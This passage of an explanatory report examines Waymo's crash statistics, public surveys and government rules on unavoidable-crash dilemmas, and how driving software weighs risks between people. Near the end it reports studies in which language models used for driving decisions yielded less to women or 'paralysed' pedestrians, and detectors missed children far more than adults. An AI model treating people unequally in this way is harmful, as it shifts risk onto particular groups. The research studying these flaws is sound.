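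The critics are right that these two numbers measure different things. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of reported collisions in Waymo's data changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a minor collision. Counting only injuries and airbag deployments avoids most of the problem, and Waymo still does far better than human drivers on those measures.

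Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car could beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues accept this, and say that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. But even if removing the worst driving halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below that.

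Waymo's cars are also newer than most. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate without making its driving any better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. But Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which one deployed were 82% less frequent than with human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes. Having fewer passengers at risk can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes.

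### Harm without a collision

These statistics don't count passing a stopped school bus or driving into a construction zone unless someone gets hurt or a car hits something. In March 2026 a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Such delays rarely appear in the reports that companies must send to NHTSA.

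Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a cyclist falls while swerving around a badly stopped robotaxi, the comparison omits the injury. Police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too, so including them only for Waymo would be unfair. But the comparison cannot show whether robotaxis cause more of these crashes than human drivers do.

Robotaxis could also add traffic, for example by driving empty between passengers. But at an injury rate 82% below the human one, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injuries rose, so empty trips are unlikely to cancel out the benefit.

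### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

No one can calculate comparable rates for the other American fleets. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reported that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, so Tesla's robotaxis have a crash count but no published mileage to divide it by.

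Tesla does publish crash figures for customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but those reflect the driver's corrections as well as the software.

IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 50 for Cruise before it stopped operating. Of Cruise's crashes, 32 happened in San Francisco with no driver in the car. Cruise's driverless crash rate there would match IIHS's human rate for the city if its cars had driven about 13 million miles there without a driver, and would be twice the human rate if they had driven half as far.

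Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with supervised and driverless driving listed separately. They also want limits on redaction, because companies had blacked out part, and sometimes all, of nearly every crash description. Until reporting improves, Waymo's results can't show how safe other companies' fleets are.

### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, 271 million miles, but people have died in crashes involving them.

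In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car. Humanoid Liability describes this as the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car with nobody inside. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that was slowing to turn right, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing (2025) reported that the rider fell into the road, where another vehicle ran over and killed them, then drove away. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). None of these accounts blames the Waymo car, although the main description of the Tempe crash comes from Waymo.

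A fair count for Waymo must include deaths that the robotaxi did not cause, because the human death rate includes people who died when somebody else hit a blameless driver. With two deaths by the end of June, the formula requires about 578 million miles. The Dallas death raises that to about 711 million. Counting only the deaths that each driver caused would reduce Waymo's known total to zero, but it would also lower the human rate. If that rate fell by half, Waymo would need 550 million miles without causing a death.

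The IIHS data provide a closer benchmark because they cover city streets in four of the same areas. Human drivers there were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate we would expect about six in 271 million miles, and Waymo had two that we know of. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, so the result favours Waymo but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. Koopman has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

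The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not show how far deaths will fall. Waymo's city figures imply that two of its three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so two of the three were probably the fatal ones. Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS death rate together suggest that only about one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers is fatal. Three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths will fall as steeply as serious injuries.

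More serious crashes have happened since June. In July a car that had hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo car, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Speeding drivers then hit Waymo cars in Los Angeles in September, Atlanta in October and Phoenix in November. The Waymo car in Phoenix had stopped at an intersection, according to The Machine Record. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, so some of the four may not qualify. If all four do, the total will rise from three to seven while the mileage, at about 4 million miles a week, grows by a third. The reduction would then be about 91% instead of 95%.

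### Other designs, versions and cities

These results reflect Waymo's whole service, which includes a learned driving model, lidar and radar, a separate check on each planned path, remote assistants and a policy of keeping to the speed limit. A fleet average doesn't show how much each part contributes. To measure the learned model's contribution, Waymo would have to run otherwise identical cars with a different controller. Its record is strong evidence that a car can rely heavily on deep learning and still crash less than people do, but it provides little evidence about a car that has only cameras and no separate check.

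The total also combines many versions of the software. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 82% in the release covering 220 million miles, and the figure is still 82%. This is reassuring, but a running total responds slowly to recent changes. If the injury rate had doubled between April and June, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. A smaller deterioration, or a new fault in one unusual situation, could easily have gone unnoticed.

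The comparison does not cover Dallas, Houston or Nashville, where Waymo already carries the public. In July, Waymo was also preparing to run cars without drivers in Denver. None of the five areas in the data gets much snow, so they offer almost no evidence about how safely the cars would drive in a Denver winter.

Crash statistics can miss very rare failures, even in the cities with the most miles. A fault that caused one serious crash every 100 million miles would have added about three crashes by the end of June. Waymo could still have reported 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and few readers would have suspected that one fault had caused half of Waymo's serious crashes.

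## Surveys and ethical codes: whom people and laws want protected

A fleet that crashes less often than human drivers will still sometimes hurt people, and its crash rate does not determine who should bear that remaining risk. The sceptics worried, among other things, that learned controllers hide trade-offs between people. We need a standard to judge whether such a trade-off is wrong. Psychologists have looked for one by surveying the public, while governments have appointed ethics committees and passed laws.

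### A brake failure at a crossing

Much of this work concerns crashes that a car cannot avoid. In an example from the Moral Machine, a website that collected people's opinions, the brakes fail on a self-driving car carrying a man, a woman and a boy. Two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing the road ahead against a "do not cross" signal. The car can either stay on course and kill all three pedestrians or swerve and kill all three passengers.

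This is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Here three people die either way, so the answer depends on something other than the number of deaths. The boy's age might matter, or the pedestrians might lose some of their claim to protection by ignoring the signal. Some people also think a car should favour its passengers over anyone else.

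### Sacrificing the passenger

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about protecting passengers, each with 182 to 451 people. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. People who imagined a relative in the car with them approved less, but their average rating of the sacrifice was still above the midpoint of the moral scale.

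They were much less keen to own such a car. On a scale from 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it always protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice the buyer and a relative to save more people. In another survey, participants divided 100 points between several kinds of software. Software that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as software for other people's cars, but only 33 as software they would buy.

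A government could solve this by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but most participants opposed that too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a rule to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the rule could therefore increase deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose a region would have 100 road deaths a year if people did all the driving and 20 if software did, and that the rule would reduce the 20 to 19. With half the driving automated, there would be 60 deaths without the rule and 59.5 with it. If the rule put off enough buyers to reduce the automated share to 49%, deaths would rise to 60.3.

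The participants answered hypothetical questions in 2015 for 25 cents each, and Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that opinions formed so early might not last. The questions also made people picture their own deaths, which someone choosing a real car would probably not do. Robotaxi passengers do not buy the car, so the operator chooses the software.

### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine compared many more considerations at once. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.6 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session and chose in each whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Each option killed a group of one to five characters and spared another.

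One dilemma in each session was completely random. The other 12 tested species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. In those 12, the site also randomly varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice.

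For each characteristic, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one side than the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 49 percentage points, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally, and weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to let the car stay on course. They also tended to favour women, fit people and people of high social status, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

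Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Respondents here favoured the young and women more strongly than elsewhere, and humans over pets less strongly.

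People from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. If a carmaker wanted to follow local opinion, its cars would have to treat jaywalkers differently in different countries.

The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. A sample of millions makes chance errors tiny, but it does not correct for the bias towards people who enjoy such a website. Some national results also depend on only about 100 people. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that policymakers should not treat the results as decisive, although they thought the sample might resemble the early users of driverless cars.

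### Offering a third answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask the car to ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this affected the results. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, using samples that roughly matched each population. Some participants had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

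Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When people could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, all except whether to save more people or fewer. Bigman and Gray argued that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted cars to discriminate by race.

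In a reply published alongside the paper, the Moral Machine's researchers objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not the third, which made equal treatment sound better. An equally accurate third option would have been for the car to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second survey, where equal treatment meant deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% of people still wanted the car to ignore gender.

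The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who adjusted a set of sliders after making their 13 decisions. Each slider ran from one preference to its opposite, such as from saving the young to saving the old, with equal treatment in the middle. The table compares the three methods.

| Characteristic | Moral Machine, two options | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Moral Machine sliders |
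|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Strongly favoured more | Most common answer was to save more | Favoured more |
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | About 80% chose equal treatment | Favoured the young |
| Crossing legally | Moderately favoured legal crossing | 53.1% favoured legal crossing (neutral wording) | Favoured legal crossing |
| Gender | Favoured women | 97.9% chose equal treatment | Equal treatment most common |
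| Social status | Favoured high status | 84.7% would ignore status (neutral wording) | Equal treatment most common |

People favoured saving more lives under all three methods, and those who could choose equal treatment mostly wanted cars to ignore gender and social status. The results for age differ between methods. The slider results may exaggerate the preference for the young, because each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier forced choices, and people often stay close to a starting point. But Bigman and Gray's results may overstate support for equality, since few people like to tell a researcher that an old person's life matters less.

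Bigman and Gray suggested that a car could treat people equally by ignoring their age and gender, or by not detecting those traits at all. This is fairly easy with a hand-written planner, because an engineer can give it only the label "pedestrian" and the person's position and speed. An end-to-end network receives the whole image, so if the drivers it learned from gave way less readily to some kinds of people, it could copy that habit without an engineer programming it. A developer could check for this by changing only a pedestrian's apparent age in a simulation and seeing whether the car's path changes. Ignoring age completely would also have a drawback, because a careful driver slows down more for a small child at the kerb than for an adult.

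### What German rules forbid

The German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission in 2016, chaired by a former constitutional court judge. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. Rule 9 conflicts with the preference for sparing the young in the Moral Machine survey. Awad and colleagues did not argue that governments should follow public opinion, but they warned of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child.

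Rule 9 also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. These two parts are hard to reconcile. The Commission's explanation starts from the constitutional court's 2006 ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. That case concerned known victims, whereas a programmer does not know who will be in a future crash. The Commission therefore thought that a rule to minimise injuries could be justified if it reduced everyone's risk equally. It compared such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

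Suppose a car must hit either a group of five people or one person standing alone, and that everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. A rule to protect the larger group reduces each person's chance of being hit from five in six to one in six, so all six have a reason to accept it beforehand. The argument fails if the same kind of person is usually the one alone. Cyclists often ride alone, for example, so the rule could raise their risk while lowering everyone else's.

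Even so, the Commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several others. Its members could not agree about cases where several people were already in immediate danger and the only question was how many could be saved. They held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, but that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. In the brake-failure example, the Commission's rules forbid favouring the boy because of his age. They probably favour the pedestrians, because the passengers are using the car that created the danger, but someone could argue that people who walk into traffic against a signal are involved too.

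According to *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars*, a legal article, the Commission's report paved the way for Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law. The law requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The law does not explicitly prohibit comparing the number of people at risk, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS. It therefore leaves open the question that divided the Commission. The legal article refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas and criticises Germany's ambition to provide a model for other countries.

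### Sharing out risk before a crash

Later guidance from the European Commission and the UK government concentrates on how a car drives before a crash becomes unavoidable. Jean-François Bonnefon, who had led the 2015 surveys, chaired a group of 14 experts advising the Commission. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), treats dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management". Under this approach, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the report's ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading up to it and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

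One of those principles is to reduce inequalities between road users. The experts proposed comparing each group's share of the harm with its share of time spent on the road. If, hypothetically, cyclists accounted for 3% of the time and 9% of the deaths, their ratio would be three. A regulator could then ask manufacturers to show how their cars reduce that ratio, for example by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more room. Reducing it must not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level, and the car must accurately and reliably recognise the people it is supposed to protect.

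The experts also suggested that cars might take more care around young children and wheelchair users. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the German ban on distinguishing people by personal features, because that ban applies to unavoidable accidents and the extra care comes earlier. But the experts admitted that it can be hard to say exactly when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. For example, a car that has moved towards the centre of the road to give a child more space may already have partly determined whom it would hit if something went wrong.

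Britain is taking a similar approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, proposes ten principles. Under the sixth, self-driving vehicles should minimise risk to their occupants and others and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the seventh, people most at risk in a collision, including children and disabled people, should receive particular consideration. None of the ten specifies whom a car should protect when it cannot protect everyone.

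The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A day later, the transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft as a foundation for regulation (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The principles could still change. The government aims to have the secondary legislation that will allow self-driving vehicles on British roads in place by the second half of 2027 (UK Government, *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*).

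A regulator would find the sixth principle difficult to check. The UK Government decided against a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results. Data on any one group of road users will be scarcer still. Waymo's crash figures, for example, do not list wheelchair users separately.

### Are such dilemmas too rare to matter?

Several critics think unavoidable crashes have received far too much attention. The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in 2020 that real dilemmas are rare, hard to detect and hard to act on. A car with enough information to select whom it hits, and enough control to do so, can usually brake instead.

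At 50 km/h, the stopping distance used for the pedestrian rule is about 21 metres. Swerving two metres sideways, with the same half-second delay and a sideways acceleration as strong as the braking, takes about 17.5 metres. The car therefore has a choice between hitting the person ahead and swerving into someone else only if it first reacts when the person is between 17.5 and 21 metres away, a stretch it covers in about a quarter of a second. At 100 km/h the stretch is about 34 metres long, so the objection is stronger for city streets than for fast roads. The objection doesn't apply if the brakes fail, but brake failures are rare.

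The Uber and Cruise crashes also support the critics, because neither car faced a choice of whom to sacrifice.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had objected in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for other reasons. It assumes that outcomes are certain, whereas a car has to act on probabilities. It also sets aside moral and legal responsibility, and it has one person deciding on the spot, when many people decide in advance how a car should behave. Awad and colleagues accepted the objection about certainty. The characters in their survey were always correctly identified and certain to live or die, which they called technologically unrealistic.

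They thought society should agree on an answer however rare these dilemmas are, and pointed out that nobody knows how often human drivers face them, because drivers who die cannot report it and those who survive may not have noticed. Bonnefon and colleagues added that even unlikely events will happen once there are millions of cars. If a dilemma came up once every 100 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would face about two a year. That is a reason to have some policy, but a developer with limited time would still save more lives by working on perception and braking.

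A better reply is that cars distribute harm even when they never face a dilemma. Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, argued in 2018 that ethicists should study everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Suppose a car passes a cyclist on a narrow road, and driving 20 centimetres closer to her raises the chance of hitting her from one in 10 million to two in 10 million but lowers the chance of a head-on collision by the same amount. If a fleet passes 100 million cyclists a year, driving closer would mean hitting about 20 of them instead of 10, with about 10 fewer head-on collisions. Some planning algorithms now explicitly calculate and distribute such risks, including the one in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

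The surveys offer little help with these everyday choices because their questions are about certain deaths, not risks. Knowing that someone would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians does not tell us how much extra risk they think a cyclist should bear to protect a passenger, or how long passengers should wait behind the cyclist to avoid adding any risk. It also does not tell us whether they would want the cyclist and the passenger to face the same risk, or would give the cyclist more protection because she has no airbag.

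## Software objectives: how trade-offs between people are encoded

Every driving system applies some figure for how much extra risk a cyclist should bear to protect a passenger, though the surveys don't give one. That figure can come from training rewards, from driving that the system copies, or from a planner's cost function, the formula that scores each possible path. Perception also affects how risk is shared, because a planner cannot allow for someone the car has not detected.

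### A cost function that counts everyone's risk

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich set out the full trade-off in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every detected road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, with harm scored from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible injury.

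A neural network supplies the probabilities by predicting where other road users will go. The harm estimate comes from a formula fitted to American crash records, and depends partly on how much the collision would change each party's speed. Suppose an 1,800 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 15 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. The difference in speed is 35 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,800/1,890 of that, or 33 km/h, and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The formula ignores age and gender, in keeping with the German ban on weighing personal characteristics, so it probably understates the harm to elderly people, who are more fragile.

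The planner uses a path above a set limit of risk only if it has no alternative, so it may have to wait behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. It compares the remaining paths on comfort, progress and risk. The risk score, which should be as low as possible, is

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The weights w set how much each part counts, and the parts are:

- J_B, the average risk to all road users, which is lowest when the total is lowest
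- J_E, the average difference in risk between any two road users
- J_M, the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 to reduce its influence
- J_R, a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger, found by multiplying each person's risk by their share of responsibility r and adding up the results

### One cyclist, one passenger

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist on either of two paths.

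| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Difference between the two people | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.012 | 0.010 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks A, which gives the cyclist twelve times the passenger's risk. One that protects whoever is worst off picks B, which cuts the cyclist's risk by two-thirds but raises the passenger's tenfold. If the planner uses only J_B and J_E, it switches from A to B once w_E is more than a tenth of w_B. An engineer who adjusts w_E for smoother driving could unknowingly change which option the planner picks.

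The definition of "worst off" also matters, because the table uses risk but J_M uses harm alone. Suppose hitting the cyclist would do harm of 0.8 on either path, and B only reduces the chance of hitting her from 1.5% to 0.5%. If any harm to the passenger would be smaller, J_M is the same for both paths and gives the planner no reason to choose B. A regulator who approved "priority for the worst-off" without reading the formula might expect it to favour B. The harm of 0.8 is also more than a hundred times the average risk on either path, so equal weights don't give the parts equal influence, and someone has to choose γ to correct for that.

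Anyone can check a published formula, and this one seems to contain a mistake. J_B divides the total risk by the number of people, but J_R does not. With two people at risk, the formula counts half of each person's risk. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.6, it also subtracts 60% of that person's risk, so on these two terms the score improves as that person's risk increases. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never seek to endanger responsible people without any benefit, so this is probably a notation error.

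### Results in 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Most of the risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

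The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish planner, while exposing other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. If this holds on real roads, protecting cyclists would require far smaller sacrifices from passengers than those in the surveys. But the simulated crashes only partly confirmed these results. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners, possibly because there were so few crashes. The other road users also followed fixed movements and did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

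They left the choice of weights to public debate and suggested that individual users might have a say. Giving users a say would hand the decision to the passenger, who has the most to gain from a selfish setting. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view. A developer could use it to compare the best path for a cyclist with the best path for the passenger.

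### How many crashes a reward function accepts

Reward functions also contain trade-offs, which researchers can calculate from the reward values. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. It studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail to compare three outcomes: completing a trip, crashing halfway, and staying parked.

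One of the nine reward functions was for crossing an intersection. The controller loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that the controller can wait for at most 20. The scores are then:

- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- a crash after two seconds: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
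- waiting until time runs out: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Let p be the chance of success at which setting off is worth exactly as much as waiting:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835

The reward therefore favours setting off even if the controller crashes in almost one attempt in six. The path is about 20 metres long, so at that rate the car would cover only about 110 metres per crash. Human drivers have about one police-reportable crash every 400,000 km, based on IIHS figures. Intersections are more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary road, but that can explain only a tiny part of the difference.

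The most cautious of the nine reward functions would permit a crash about every kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimated is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Seven of the nine gave a higher score for driving halfway and crashing than for staying parked, although one of those was for a racing game. In the reward published with the CARLA simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 point and wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002. Driving 500 metres and then crashing scores about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

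The trained controllers did not necessarily crash that often. In CARLA a crash ends the drive, so a controller that crashes halfway forfeits about 500 points it could have earned by carrying on. But that incentive shrinks as the destination gets closer. Ten metres before the end, a controller that crashes loses only a dozen points or so. Researchers also have a reason to keep the penalties low, because a controller penalised too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

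### What hitting a person costs

The same reward functions also penalise hitting a person. In one of them, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same as for hitting a fixed obstacle at the same speed. That conflicts with Germany's Rule 7, which puts people before property.

Another reward function, for a system called CIRL, subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle, 50 for hitting a tree or a pole, and 100 for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane. Spending one second in that lane to avoid someone therefore loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting them. A collision also ends the drive, so the controller can't earn points for the rest of the trip, and swerving would usually still score higher. But the controller earns about 600 points a second at 60 km/h, so hitting the person would score higher if less than a second and a half of the trip remained.

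Probably no one meant to value people this way. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight said they had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the controller drove acceptably. That process can remove bad behaviour that the researchers see in testing, but it may miss a poor trade-off in a situation that rarely comes up.

### Copying human drivers

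A controller trained by imitation has no such numbers. It learns the speeds, gaps and yielding habits in its recordings, though training can also alter them. Suppose half the recorded drivers leave a cyclist one metre of space and half leave two, in otherwise identical situations. A network trained to minimise squared error will leave 1.5 metres, which none of the drivers did.

Human habits can also be unfair. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites US studies which found that drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross than white pedestrians. A network can exaggerate such a difference. If the recorded drivers yield to one group 60% of the time and to another 45%, and the network can tell the groups apart, a controller that always takes the most likely action will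 always yield to the first group and never to the second.

Yoldas and colleagues tested general-purpose language models, which some researchers now use to make driving decisions. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a personal characteristic, and asked whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 stopped 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, but 61% when the pedestrian was a woman. It stopped 10% of the time for a "paralysed" pedestrian. Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time for a "paralysed" pedestrian, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability description. But Mistral stopped slightly more often for women than for men, and most of the differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

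The models may have processed "paralysed" as meaning that the person could not step into the road, though a safe driver would still stop. Yoldas and colleagues also counted whichever answer the model gave the higher probability, so a small change in probability could flip the recorded answer. None of these models had been trained on driving logs, so the test doesn't measure how much bias a controller learns from human drivers. The test does show that a system can treat pedestrians differently without anyone having written a rule to do so.

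### Who decides which path is better

Developers increasingly adjust an imitator with preference training, which teaches a network to favour one possible path over another. A common method is direct preference optimisation. In the version described in *DriveDPO* (2025), training minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(a_w)/π_ref(a_w)) − log(π(a_l)/π_ref(a_l))])

a_w is the preferred path and a_l is the rejected one. π is the probability the network gives a path, π_ref is the probability a fixed reference copy gives it, β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the network starts out identical to the reference copy, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the preferred path's probability and halving the rejected one's reduces the loss to 0.22.

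The formula has no term for cyclists or passengers, so any trade-off between them depends on who or what picks the preferred path. In *DriveDPO*, a separate scoring model picks the best and worst of several candidate paths. *TakeAD* (2025) builds its pairs from moments when an expert took over from the driving model. Cyclists can't take over, and if the experts sit in the car, as safety drivers do, they may object to hard braking more readily than to passing a cyclist closely.

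*VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to compare the paths. The controller trained on these comparisons scored 8.16 on a measure based on human ratings, and a version trained on people's preferences scored 8.01. The model supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene and people supplied only three, so the higher score doesn't show that the model's judgement was better. If the model had biases like those Yoldas and colleagues found, training could pass them on to the controller.

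According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these methods, their success depends critically on how well the comparisons reflect what people really want. The survey also describes a system that adapts to one person's driving habits. Personalising how gently the car brakes seems harmless, but a passenger in a hurry could also teach the car to leave cyclists less room.

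Reinforcement learning can take other people's risk into account more directly. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a controller called EthicAR. In one scene, on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, it stayed behind a cyclist instead of forcing its way past, and the risk it imposed on others stayed at or below 0.1 until the end of the scene. The researchers selected this scene and three others as illustrations, so the results do not show how often EthicAR would behave this way in ordinary traffic.

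### People the detector misses

All of this assumes that the car has detected everyone. In the worked example, if the software misses the cyclist, it calculates a risk of 0.001 on path A and 0.010 on path B. It will then choose A as long as the passenger's risk has a weight above zero.

Li, Sarro and colleagues' *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023) tested whether pedestrian detectors miss some people more than others. They ran eight research detectors on street photographs and labelled the pedestrians by hand, including 19,524 adults and 591 children. The results changed between versions of the paper. They posted it in August 2023 and had revised it twice by April 2024, when its title was *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

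| Average over eight detectors | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 26.91% | 23.75% |
| Children missed | 46.57% | 43.89% |
| Gap between children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Gap between darker and lighter skin | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |
| Gap between women and men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |

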